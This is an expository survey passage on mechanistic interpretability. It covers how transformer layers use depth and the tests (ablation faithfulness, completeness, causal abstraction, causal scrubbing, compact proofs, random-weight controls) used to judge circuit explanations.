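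Gupta and colleagues also describe the early layers as guessing common words. In Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the model's final prediction. But the tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, and when a layer contains little information, the lens matches it best by assigning high probability to common tokens. These early predictions of common tokens may therefore come from the lens rather than the model.

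### Do later layers build on earlier ones?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this more directly. They ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B and recorded the vector uₗ that each layer l added to the residual stream. Then they skipped one layer, recorded the new additions ūₗ of the layers after it, and computed

‖uₗ − ūₗ‖ / ‖uₗ‖.

A value of 0 means that layer l adds the same thing with or without the skipped layer, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as what layer l originally added. They took the maximum over all tokens and prompts because a model might need some of its late layers only rarely.

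Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what later layers did much more than skipping one in the second half. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the next token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half does important but largely independent work on the current prediction. On this evidence, the first half looks more like a hierarchy and the second half more like an ensemble.

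In another version of the experiment, they skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain position and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because a layer's output at one position can influence later positions only through attention in higher layers, and the higher a layer is, the fewer layers remain above it. But this would explain a gradual decline better than the sharp drop they found near the middle.

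If a model solves a problem in steps, with each step using the result of the one before, problems with more steps should need later layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score,

d = (1·e₁ + 2·e₂ + … + L·e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L),

where eₗ is the effect of skipping layer l on future tokens. In a model with four layers whose effects are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If all four layers matter equally, it is 2.5. They tried questions that require chaining several facts and maths problems of different difficulty, with 20 examples per level. The score didn't rise with difficulty on either.

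To find when the model stops needing each token of a prompt, they also replaced that token's activation in a given layer with an average. In arithmetic problems, every number mattered until about the middle of the network, including numbers that only a later step of the calculation should need. The results were less clear for a two-step question.

Finally, they trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers. This counts against the simplest hierarchy, in which the larger model performs the same 28 steps and then 20 new ones. But each level of a hierarchy could also take up more layers in a larger model. The larger model could also do a small amount of new computation that a good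 average match doesn't reveal, and they tested only this pair of models.

Most of the main results come from Llama 3.1 70B and ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. Other Llama and Qwen 3 models gave broadly similar results, except for Qwen 3 32B. Its early layers seemed to work independently, and it began to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40.

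The transformer design also doesn't seem to force a model to use a fixed depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, the models used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning (further training) a pretrained Llama model on the same kind of problem had little effect. The big models don't seem to use their depth efficiently, but across 132 models with public weights, deeper ones scored better on benchmarks even after controlling for width.

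### How many layers does a model use?

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put a number on this for Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Effective depth is the number of layers that contribute substantially to a computation, and they measured it in three ways:

- the layer where updates stop opposing the residual stream on average and start reinforcing it
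- the layer where the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the logit lens's five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 30%.

For the 64-layer base model on GSM8K, the three measures give layers 46, 57 and 59. By the last measure, the model's candidates for the next token don't resemble its final ones until more than 90% of the way through its layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the second half only refines a prediction, though the logit lens may fail to detect similar candidates in earlier layers.

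Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use a stable fraction of their layers, but by the first measure the fraction for base models on GSM8K ranges from 0.43 to 0.73. They also found no consistent increase in the fraction on harder tasks, or in models trained to write long chains of thought. The result for those models suggests that they reason better because they write more steps. This matters for how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. The researchers acknowledge that the measures are unstable. For one small reasoning model, the second measure gave an effective depth of 20 on an easy language task, 24 on competition maths and 1 on GSM8K.

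A measure based on the similarity of layers' states gives much smaller numbers. Gahtan and colleagues use

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average similarity between states that are k layers apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If all the states are identical, D is 1. If they are completely dissimilar, D is L. But in a running sum whose updates are unrelated and equally large, D is only 2L/(L + 1), or 1.97 for 64 layers. The 64-layer Qwen3.5 model scores 1.34, and the same architecture with random weights scores about 1.4. A number that training hardly changes can't reveal much about what the model has learned to do with its layers.

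### Three ways to use depth

Liu and colleagues compare three regimes that correspond closely to the accounts in the table. Compositional assembly matches the hierarchical-feature account, in which each layer adds a level of abstraction. Procedural assembly matches the smooth version of iterative refinement, and ensemble averaging matches the ensemble account.

They first measured how far each layer of Pythia-410m turns the state of each token, using two million tokens of web text. The first and last of its 24 layers turned the state by nearly 90 degrees, and most of the others by a much smaller, fairly constant angle. About 99.6% of the tokens fell in a cluster whose states kept turning evenly through the middle layers, and the other 0.4% fell in one whose states stopped changing early. The tokens they checked in the small cluster were the first tokens of documents.

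Under compositional assembly, they argue, simple inputs should finish early and difficult ones should keep changing, so 99.6% of tokens don't fit. That doesn't necessarily follow, because the measurement shows only how much each layer changes the state, not what the change is for. An even series of turns is also consistent with each layer building a new feature of about the same size, and a token whose own prediction is easy may still need processing because later tokens depend on it.

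In deeper Pythia models, the angle per middle layer shrank roughly in proportion to 1/depth. This is better evidence against the idea that each layer adds a new level, because the extra layers seem to divide up existing work. But the deeper models are generally also wider, so depth may not be the only cause.

Successive updates pointed in largely unrelated directions, often close to a right angle apart, which fits averaging better than a smooth path. But when Liu and colleagues trained small networks to follow a path that was smooth by construction, the angles between successive updates were smaller, though still far from zero. Large angles alone therefore can't rule out a smooth path. Gahtan and colleagues report that the updates in their models are correlated. This is compatible with large angles because they measured whether two layers separate the same passages of text from one another.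 For example, two layers could each add a vector whenever the text is French, and the two vectors could be perpendicular.

### How loss should fall with depth

The accounts make sharper predictions about loss. Suppose h is the state after the last layer and h* is the state that would give the lowest loss. Near a minimum, the extra loss grows with the square of the distance from it:

extra loss ≈ c‖h − h*‖².

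In an ensemble of ℓ layers, the final error is the average of the layers' errors. If those errors are independent, with mean zero and expected squared length s², the variance formula with r = 0 gives their average an expected squared length of s²/ℓ, so the extra loss is proportional to 1/ℓ.

On a smooth path, each layer takes a step of length 1/ℓ. It treats the rate of change as constant, while the true rate drifts during the step by an amount proportional to 1/ℓ. The error from one step is roughly the drift times the length of the step, or 1/ℓ². If the errors from different steps are independent, their squares add up:

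ℓ × (1/ℓ²)² = 1/ℓ³.

This assumes that training has converged. Before then, each layer's rate also has a small error that doesn't shrink with depth. Each error contributes δᵢ/ℓ, and the errors add up as in an ensemble, so the extra loss is again proportional to 1/ℓ.

Correlated errors change both results. In an ensemble, they leave a floor that extra depth can't lower, as in the variance formula. If all the steps on a smooth path err in the same direction, the total error is ℓ × 1/ℓ² = 1/ℓ, and the extra loss is proportional to 1/ℓ². This happened in the earlier example with f(s) = 2s, where every step fell short by the same amount. Doubling the depth therefore divides the extra loss by two for independent averaging. For a converged smooth path, it divides the extra loss by eight if the errors are independent and by four if they are fully aligned.

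Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with toy networks. A "teacher" network with 128 layers generated the data, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to match its output. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, its state followed a smooth path. In that case, the students' extra loss scaled with depth with an exponent near 1 at first and near 3 after enough training. When every teacher layer had its own random weights, the path was more like a random walk, and the exponent stayed close to 1. A student architecture that follows smooth paths more accurately improved the exponent to about 4 for the smooth teacher, but did not improve it for the random one.

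For real models, they fitted the formula

L = a/m^α + b/ℓ^β + c/D^γ + L₀

to 203 results reconstructed from the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study how performance depends on size and data. Here m is the width, ℓ is the depth, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. The depth exponent β came out at 1.2 ± 0.3. Leaving out the first and last layers, which seem to do something different, gave 1.1 ± 0.2.

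An exponent of 3 is clearly a bad fit, so a fully trained smooth path is unlikely to explain most of the loss. Averaging isn't the only remaining explanation, because smooth refinement also gives an exponent near 1 if training is incomplete. In the toy experiments, the exponent stayed near 1 longest when the teacher put most of the probability on a few outputs. Language is often similar, since many next tokens are nearly certain, and developers usually stop training language models while the loss is still falling. Liu and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because they want to describe converged models, but the Chinchilla models may not have converged in this sense.

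The formula is also an assumption. It gives width and depth separate terms, but the deeper Chinchilla models also tend to be wider, so the effects of width and depth are hard to distinguish. The formula fits well, with an average error of 0.4%, but Liu and colleagues accept that another mechanism could produce the same scaling.

### Family relations

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) looked for a hierarchy on a task where the number of steps is known. The model read a chain of family relations and named the relation between two people. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The chains had 2 to 10 links, and every answer was a single token, so the model had to compute the answer before writing anything.

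Using the logit lens on pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, they found that in most of the smaller models, accuracy rose at about the same layer for short and long chains. These models were bad at the task, so their results are little evidence of how many layers it takes to solve. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answer appeared several layers earlier for easier problems than for harder ones.

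They also used activation patching to follow a single relation through the network. They changed one word in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and then restored the original activation at one position and layer. If restoring it at the changed word no longer brought back the original answer, the model had already moved the information elsewhere. If restoring it at the last token was enough, all the relevant information had arrived there. Models generally started moving information earlier when the chain was longer. The information also reached the last token earlier, but this pattern disappeared in stories with a wider range of relations.

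The evidence was clearer after fine-tuning on the task. When Curth and colleagues updated all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the right answer to longer chains appeared in later layers, as the hierarchical account predicts. But these models lost their general language ability, and they did worse on chains of 11 to 15 links, which were longer than any in training. Models that received only small changes to their attention weights handled the longer chains well and kept their language ability. Their answers appeared at about the same depth regardless of chain length, although they used more layers to move information between words when the chain was longer.

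Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers on harder problems, but pretraining on ordinary text gives them only a weak tendency to do so. One reason may be that a general model needs its layers for other things, such as assembling tokens into words.

The last layers don't always improve an answer, either. On chains of 10 links, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy in its middle layers but only 10% at the output, where its top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect this happened because the model was trained on a different prompt format.

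### Why averages can hide composition

Curth and colleagues suggest that Hu and colleagues missed adaptive use of depth because they defined difficulty loosely and averaged over all the tokens of an answer. Most tokens in a worked solution are easy, even when the problem is hard. Suppose 49 of an answer's 50 tokens have an effective depth of 40 layers and the other has an effective depth of 60. The average is 40.4, which looks the same as 40 in a noisy measurement.

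The depth a model needs seems to vary from token to token. Gupta and colleagues found that punctuation and words like "the" became the tuned lens's top prediction at much earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. In answers with several tokens, such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the rest.

The same problem affects the fit of loss to depth. Suppose one token in 1,000 requires a calculation that only a deeper model can do, and the deeper model reduces the loss on that token from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by 0.004. If the total loss is about 2.5, the fit's typical error of 0.4% is about 0.01, more than twice that drop. Ensemble averaging could therefore account for almost all of the measured improvement even if those rare tokens are the ones people care about most.

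Csordás and colleagues tried to avoid this by taking the maximum effect over tokens. But if easy and hard problems both contain one token that is very sensitive to a skipped layer, that token determines the result for both. Averaging over layers can also mislead. *DepthBench* (2026), which compares how different architectures use their layers, warns that in almost all architectures the first few layers are so important that they can dominate an overall score and hide differences among later layers.

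The two-step route from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a question has to be very specific to reveal composition. The route may be only a small part of what the model computes on that prompt, and almost none of what it computes on average.

### Groups of layers

Liu and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these findings. A model may contain a few groups of layers, each with a different function and using the output of the groups before it. Within a group, many layers perform roughly the same function and reduce error by averaging. A deeper model has larger groups rather than more of them, so its loss falls as 1/depth even though the order of the groups is essential. Greff and colleagues also describe a hierarchy of stages in residual networks, but in their account the layers within a stage refine rather than average.

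They illustrate the idea with Pythia-12B and the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which made the model fail, and then restored one hidden state at a time. The answer came back when they restored a state at those tokens in an earlier range of layers, or the state at "downtown" in a later range. The model seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle first and then extract the city from it.

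Good evidence supports the order of the groups. The experiment on "Seattle" covers only one prompt and one model, because the smaller Pythia models gave the right answer almost no probability to begin with. But its result agrees with the two phases that Gupta and colleagues found by patching, and with the sharp change that Csordás and colleagues found near the middle of Llama. The special role of the first layer is even better established, since every deletion study found it.

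Averaging within the groups is mostly conjecture. Liu and colleagues point out that restoring the state after any one of several layers was enough to recover the answer, though how well this worked fluctuated from layer to layer. They take this as a sign of noisy, redundant computation. But a restored state contains everything the previous layers added. If a single layer had retrieved the fact, the fact would stay in the residual stream, and restoring the state after any of the next ten layers would also recover the answer. To show averaging, researchers would need to isolate what each layer adds and check that the layers estimate the same quantity with errors that cancel.

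The claim that deeper models have more groups is also tentative. It rests on comparing Pythia-12B with published results for three other models of 28 to 48 layers, and the models also differ in ways other than depth. A cleaner test would be to train several models that differ only in number of layers and check whether the deeper ones ever gain an additional group.

### Models nobody has tested

The largest model in these studies is Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, and it appears only in some of Csordás and colleagues' additional experiments. Curth and colleagues stopped at 14 billion parameters because patching takes a lot of compute. None of the studies covers the leading commercial models, since outside researchers can't edit their activations. The studies also leave out the large mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights, and models with several parallel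 residual streams, such as DeepSeek-V4.

Work from the second half of 2026 addresses only a little of this. Gahtan and colleagues included Qwen3.5 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but measured the similarity of states and didn't test composition. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) studies recursive language models, which apply the same layers repeatedly and so might work through a problem one step at a time. In the two models it evaluates, separate repetitions contributed almost nothing. Both models had far less training than is now normal, so they may not have learned to use the repetitions.

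## Tests an explanation of a network should pass

The case for any account of how networks compute rests on explanations of particular behaviours, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin". These explanations can be convincing but wrong. Researchers have devised several tests to detect wrong explanations, but every test misses some, and some tests also count against true ones.

### The indirect-object circuit

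Much of this work uses one example from GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The heads in a layer work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". On average, the model scores the right name 3.56 higher than the other name, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

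The explanation is a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and record its position. Others pass this information to a group of "name movers", which then attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. A few heads lower the score of the correct name, possibly to limit the loss when the model is wrong.

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues switched off the heads outside it. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average gap between the two names' scores. The circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, which means that

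|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

An explanation can pass this test without being a good one, since the whole network passes perfectly and explains nothing. Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit that left out the heads that make the right name less likely and some of the reserve heads that take over if the name movers fail. It came within about 0.1 of the model's performance, so it scored better than the fuller circuit. The MLPs also kept running in every experiment, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit relies on components that the explanation leaves out.

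Completeness is the requirement that the circuit contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose that a model has two identical sub-circuits, C₁ and C₂, and that either one is enough to produce the right answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, but it is only half of the mechanism. The missing half shows up if one removes the same components K from both the circuit and the model and then compares them:

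|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|.

Here C∖K means C without the components in K. If K is C₁, nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still works because it has C₂, so the difference is large. For a complete circuit, the difference is small for every choice of K.

Trying every choice of K is impractical, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and the differences were small. They then looked for the worst case by choosing the components of K one at a time, and found differences as large as 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's score gap. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) Most of the sets they found this way mixed heads from different groups and had no obvious interpretation. The large differences show that the circuit is incomplete, which they would not have discovered from the random subsets alone.

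Minimality excludes components that do nothing. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K for which removing v as well makes a real difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|.

The formula needs K because of redundancy. In the example with two sub-circuits, removing part of C₁ has no effect until C₂ is removed too. Every head in the indirect-object circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original score gap. But 1% is a low threshold, and the researchers could choose a K that helped each head pass.

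Other published circuits have mixed results. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that a circuit for completing Python documentation passed a test of minimality, but that two of the circuits it tested could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal part of the network that is responsible for a task, so those two don't yet qualify under its definition.

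Wang and colleagues also used their explanation to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the one that occurs twice, repeating both names should make it err more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% normally. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is better evidence than a high faithfulness score because the researchers hadn't used sentences of this kind to find the circuit. They concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit, and that some heads behave in ways their analysis doesn't cover when both names repeat.

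### How the ablation affects the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several other ways and got very different scores. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections between components, but tested it by ablating whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections, at the positions in the sentence that the circuit specifies, the typical score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if the ablation removes something that lowers the model's score for the right answer. Replacing activations with those from one other sentence, rather than with an average over many, gave lower scores.

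The result even depends on whether one averages before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's score gap is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100% of the model's performance. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

The example also shows how a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on either prompt. Miller and colleagues found this in the real circuit, where a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get that high when the full model barely prefers one name, because the percentage then has a very small denominator. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

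Some of these choices have a right answer. If an explanation consists of connections, for example, one should ablate connections. Other choices depend on what the explanation is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program, so we know how it works. The transformer outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with zeros destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Replacing it with the activation from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

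The same applies to GPT-2 small. When ablated activations are set to zero, a faithful circuit has to include whatever makes the model produce a name rather than some other word. Replacing them with their averages supplies that information, so the circuit only has to account for which name the model produces. A figure like 87% therefore doesn't mean much unless one knows which ablation produced it.

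### Copying an intermediate value

Ablation can show which components matter, but it reveals much less about what they compute. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. Researchers match each variable in a simple algorithm with a part of the network, and the algorithm passes if changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computing a + b + c first computes S = a + b, stores S at a particular location, and then adds c. For the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9 and the output is 15. A researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies the activation at that location from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If the hypothesis is right, the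 output is 12, the sum of S from the second run (9) and c from the first (3).

Other possibilities give different outputs. If the location stores only a, the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it stores the final total, the output is 15. If the network doesn't use the location at all, the output stays at 6, even if a probe can read a + b from it perfectly.

This operation is an interchange intervention, which is activation patching by another name. The difference is in how researchers use it. They often patch to see whether an output moves towards a different answer, whereas here the algorithm predicts the exact output in advance. One correct prediction could be luck, so they repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy:

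IIA = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tried).

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) measures an explanation's faithfulness by how well it predicts what happens when the network's internal values change. This makes calling an explanation faithful a stronger claim than the one Wang and colleagues make for their circuit.

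Two networks that give the same answers can differ in whether they implement a given algorithm. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs and is correct on all four combinations. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. For each of the 16 ordered pairs of combinations, either variable's value on one combination can be replaced with its value on the other, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output matched the algorithm's on 26 of them (81.25%). Training the network on the algorithm's outputs for these swaps raised this to 100% without changing the network's answers on the four original combinations.

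A figure like 81.25% is hard to judge without knowing what a useless hypothesis would score. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm first decides whether each pair matches. If there are three shapes, a random pair matches a third of the time. Suppose a researcher picks a location that the network doesn't use and claims that it stores whether the first pair matches. Replacing its activation with the one from another input never changes the output. The algorithm also predicts no change when the first pairs of the two inputs both match or both fail to match. This happens with probability 1/9 + 4/9, so an unused location scores about 56%. In the addition task, with digits from 0 to 9, it would score only about 7%, because two random pairs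 of digits rarely have the same sum.

Networks often spread a value over many neurons, so copying a few individual neurons could transfer parts of several values at once. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) handles this by rotating the activations into new coordinates before the swap and rotating them back afterwards. If a value lies along a single direction u of length 1, the swap replaces the activation vector h with

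h + u(u · (g − h)),

where g is the vector from the other run. The result matches g along u and h in every other direction.

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers can miss structure that is really there if they test the wrong locations or directions. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the proposed algorithm. A high score isn't conclusive either. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat a match as necessary but not sufficient, partly because several algorithms can match the same network.

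### Replacing everything that shouldn't matter

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes a test that makes as many replacements as the hypothesis allows and checks that performance stays the same, whereas an interchange intervention changes a value and checks that the output changes as predicted.

In the adding network, the input (1, 2, 3) gives the output 6. According to the hypothesis, the output depends only on S and c, which are both 3 here. It should therefore be safe to take c from any input that ends in 3, and S from any input whose first two numbers add up to 3, such as (0, 3, 7). The procedure then does the same for S, which is supposed to depend only on a and b. The network recomputes S using a from another input that starts with 0, such as (0, 8, 1), and b from another with 3 in the middle, such as (5, 3, 2). Anything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant comes from an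 input chosen at random. If the hypothesis is right, the output is still 6, although the activations come from several inputs.

Causal scrubbing tests what the hypothesis leaves out as well as what it includes. Suppose the network stores a + b where the hypothesis says it does, but b also affects the output by a second route. Causal scrubbing puts a random value into that route, which spoils the answer. Interchange interventions can detect the second route too, but they leave the rest of the network outside the swapped location as it was, so they don't directly test the claim that the rest is irrelevant.

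Calling a component irrelevant usually means that its activation contains no useful information about a particular input, not that the network could do without the component altogether. Redwood Research therefore prefers to replace the activation with one from another real input, rather than with zero or an average. This removes the information but keeps the component's values in their normal range.

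Vague hypotheses pass easily because they allow hardly any replacements. One example is the hypothesis that the output depends in some way on the whole input. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and gradually making it more specific while checking that performance holds up. In their study of a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced, they first claimed that three heads pass the important information to the output, then made a claim about what two of those heads depend on.

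Even a specific hypothesis can pass causal scrubbing and be wrong, because the method checks only which inputs the network treats as equivalent at each step. The hypothesis that the location stores 2S + 1 would do exactly as well as the hypothesis that it stores S, because both group the inputs in the same way. Redwood Research accepts that the method can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis, but considers it strict enough to be useful.

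### Explanation as compression

A good explanation should also save work. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure this by the length of a proof that a network reaches at least a certain accuracy. If an explanation captures how the network works, a proof that uses it should be shorter than one that doesn't, for the same guaranteed accuracy. They tested this on small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers.

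Suppose a network takes four whole numbers as input, each from 0 to 63. The most direct proof of its accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, almost 17 million, and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

A shorter proof could use the explanation that one attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a simplified version, the head gives each number v an amount of attention proportional to e^s(v), where s(v) is a score. If the largest number's score is at least g higher than the other three, its share of the attention is at least

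1 / (1 + 3e⁻ᵍ),

or about 87% for g = 3. The proof then needs only the 64 attention scores and a 64 × 64 table of how much attending to each number raises the score of each possible answer. That is 4,160 values instead of 17 million runs.

The short proof doesn't examine the inputs one by one, so it has to assume that the three smaller numbers always have their worst possible effect, even if no real input is that bad. The accuracy it guarantees is therefore lower than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that their shorter proofs tended to give weaker guarantees, and that the guarantees were better when the explanation behind the proof matched the network more closely.

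The comparison has to be between proofs of the same guarantee, because proving a trivial guarantee, such as accuracy of at least 0%, requires no explanation of the network. A proof might also be short because of a mathematical trick that doesn't help anyone understand the network.

An explanation that correctly describes the main mechanism can also fail the test, because the proof based on it may guarantee very little. Real weights contain many small irregularities that follow no pattern. The proof can't show that these mostly cancel, so it has to allow for the worst that each could do, and the allowances accumulate from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues identify this as a central obstacle to short proofs.

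### Comparison with untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, so it contains no learned computation. If a method finds as much structure in an untrained network as in a trained one, its result for the trained network isn't evidence that training created the structure. Gahtan and colleagues' measure of effective depth has this problem.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the control to sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia models and of the same models with random weights. They then had language models describe each dictionary entry from examples of text that activated it, and scored how well the descriptions predicted where else the entry would be active. The scores were often similar for the trained and random models.

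Even a random transformer represents different tokens as different input vectors, and its random layers can leave them distinguishable. An autoencoder can then learn an entry that is active whenever the text contains the word "river", and a description of that entry will be accurate. But the entry reflects structure in the text rather than anything the network has learned to compute.

The result is a good reason not to treat high description scores as evidence of learned features. It isn't evidence that the features found in trained models are meaningless, because entries with similar scores can be very different. An entry for one word and an entry for legal language might be equally easy to describe, but a random network is much more likely to produce the first. One remedy is to also measure how abstract the entries are.

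Intervening on the network gives a more decisive answer. A network with random weights doesn't complete the prompt about Dallas with "Austin", and swapping one dictionary entry for another won't make it answer "Sacramento". Heap and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't affect the evidence from the Texas features.

But for the same reason, a random network is too easy a control for tests that involve intervention. A trained network that probably lacks the proposed structure is a harder control. In their 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how the meanings of two sentences are related, on a data set with a known tree-structured solution. One network, based on the pretrained transformer BERT, was right on 88% of new examples and partly matched the tree-structured algorithm. The other, an older type of network called an LSTM, was right on only 46% and showed no such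 match. This makes it less likely that the method finds the algorithm in every network researchers test, although the two networks also differ in architecture and pretraining.

### Redundancy and averages

These tests suit some kinds of explanation better than others. The hierarchical-feature account makes claims about particular intermediate features, which interchange interventions can test directly. The hypothesis that a network stores a + b is a simple example of such a claim. A high score supports the account for the inputs tested, but it doesn't show how much of the network works the same way.

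The ensemble account is harder to test fairly. If a circuit has to be as small as possible, a true explanation that includes redundancy will score worse than a false one that leaves it out. In the example with two sub-circuits, C₁ alone is half the size of the full mechanism and equally faithful. The last layer of Doimo and colleagues' wide networks is a more extreme case, because a random 100 or so of its 512 neurons could classify almost all the training images. A search for the smallest faithful circuit could return any of an enormous number of such groups, and each would leave out about 400 useful neurons as if they were irrelevant.

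Wang and colleagues' definition of minimality is fairer because it lets researchers remove a set of redundant parts, K, before they test a component. But if 512 neurons contribute equally, each supplies only about 0.2% of the total, well below the 1% that every head in the indirect-object circuit reached. If researchers first remove all but 50 of the neurons, each remaining neuron supplies 2% of what is left. Any neuron could then look necessary with a suitable choice of K, and the minimal circuit would be the whole layer.

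A purely statistical explanation does even worse on these tests. The variance formula may correctly predict how much more accurate a layer becomes as it gets wider, but it doesn't specify what any particular neuron does. It therefore can't predict the effect of copying one activation from another run, and it doesn't identify a circuit that could be faithful or complete. It may not shorten a proof of accuracy either. Averaging works because errors usually cancel, but a proof has to either rule out the case where they all point the same way or allow for it.

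Such an explanation should instead be tested on groups of components. Doimo and colleagues ran a test of this kind with random groups of neurons and found that the statistical explanation stops working when the groups are small.

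## When rival explanations pass the same tests

Tests can rule out bad explanations and still leave more than one standing. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, apply this idea to neural networks. They call an explanation of a network's behaviour identifiable if no other explanation passes the same fixed set of tests.

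Two explanations that pass the same tests may answer different questions, in which case they aren't rivals. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ on the algorithm or on which part of the network carries it out. By this standard, the ensemble and hierarchical-feature accounts conflict only where they make different claims about the same computation.

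### Counting explanations of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to search the possible explanations systematically. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates compute XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". An explanation has to specify which combination the network uses and which neurons compute the intermediate steps.

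The circuit-first strategy is to look for a part of the network that can do the task alone, then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they assigned a logic gate to every neuron and kept every assignment consistent with the neurons' activations. This left an average of about 536 assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

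The total is so high partly because the same activations can fit more than one gate. Suppose a neuron has inputs A and B, and its activation is 0 when both are off, 1 when only one is on and 2 when both are on. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes "A or B". If only activations above 1.5 count, it computes "A and B". Each reading remains possible if some choice of gates for the later neurons is consistent with it.

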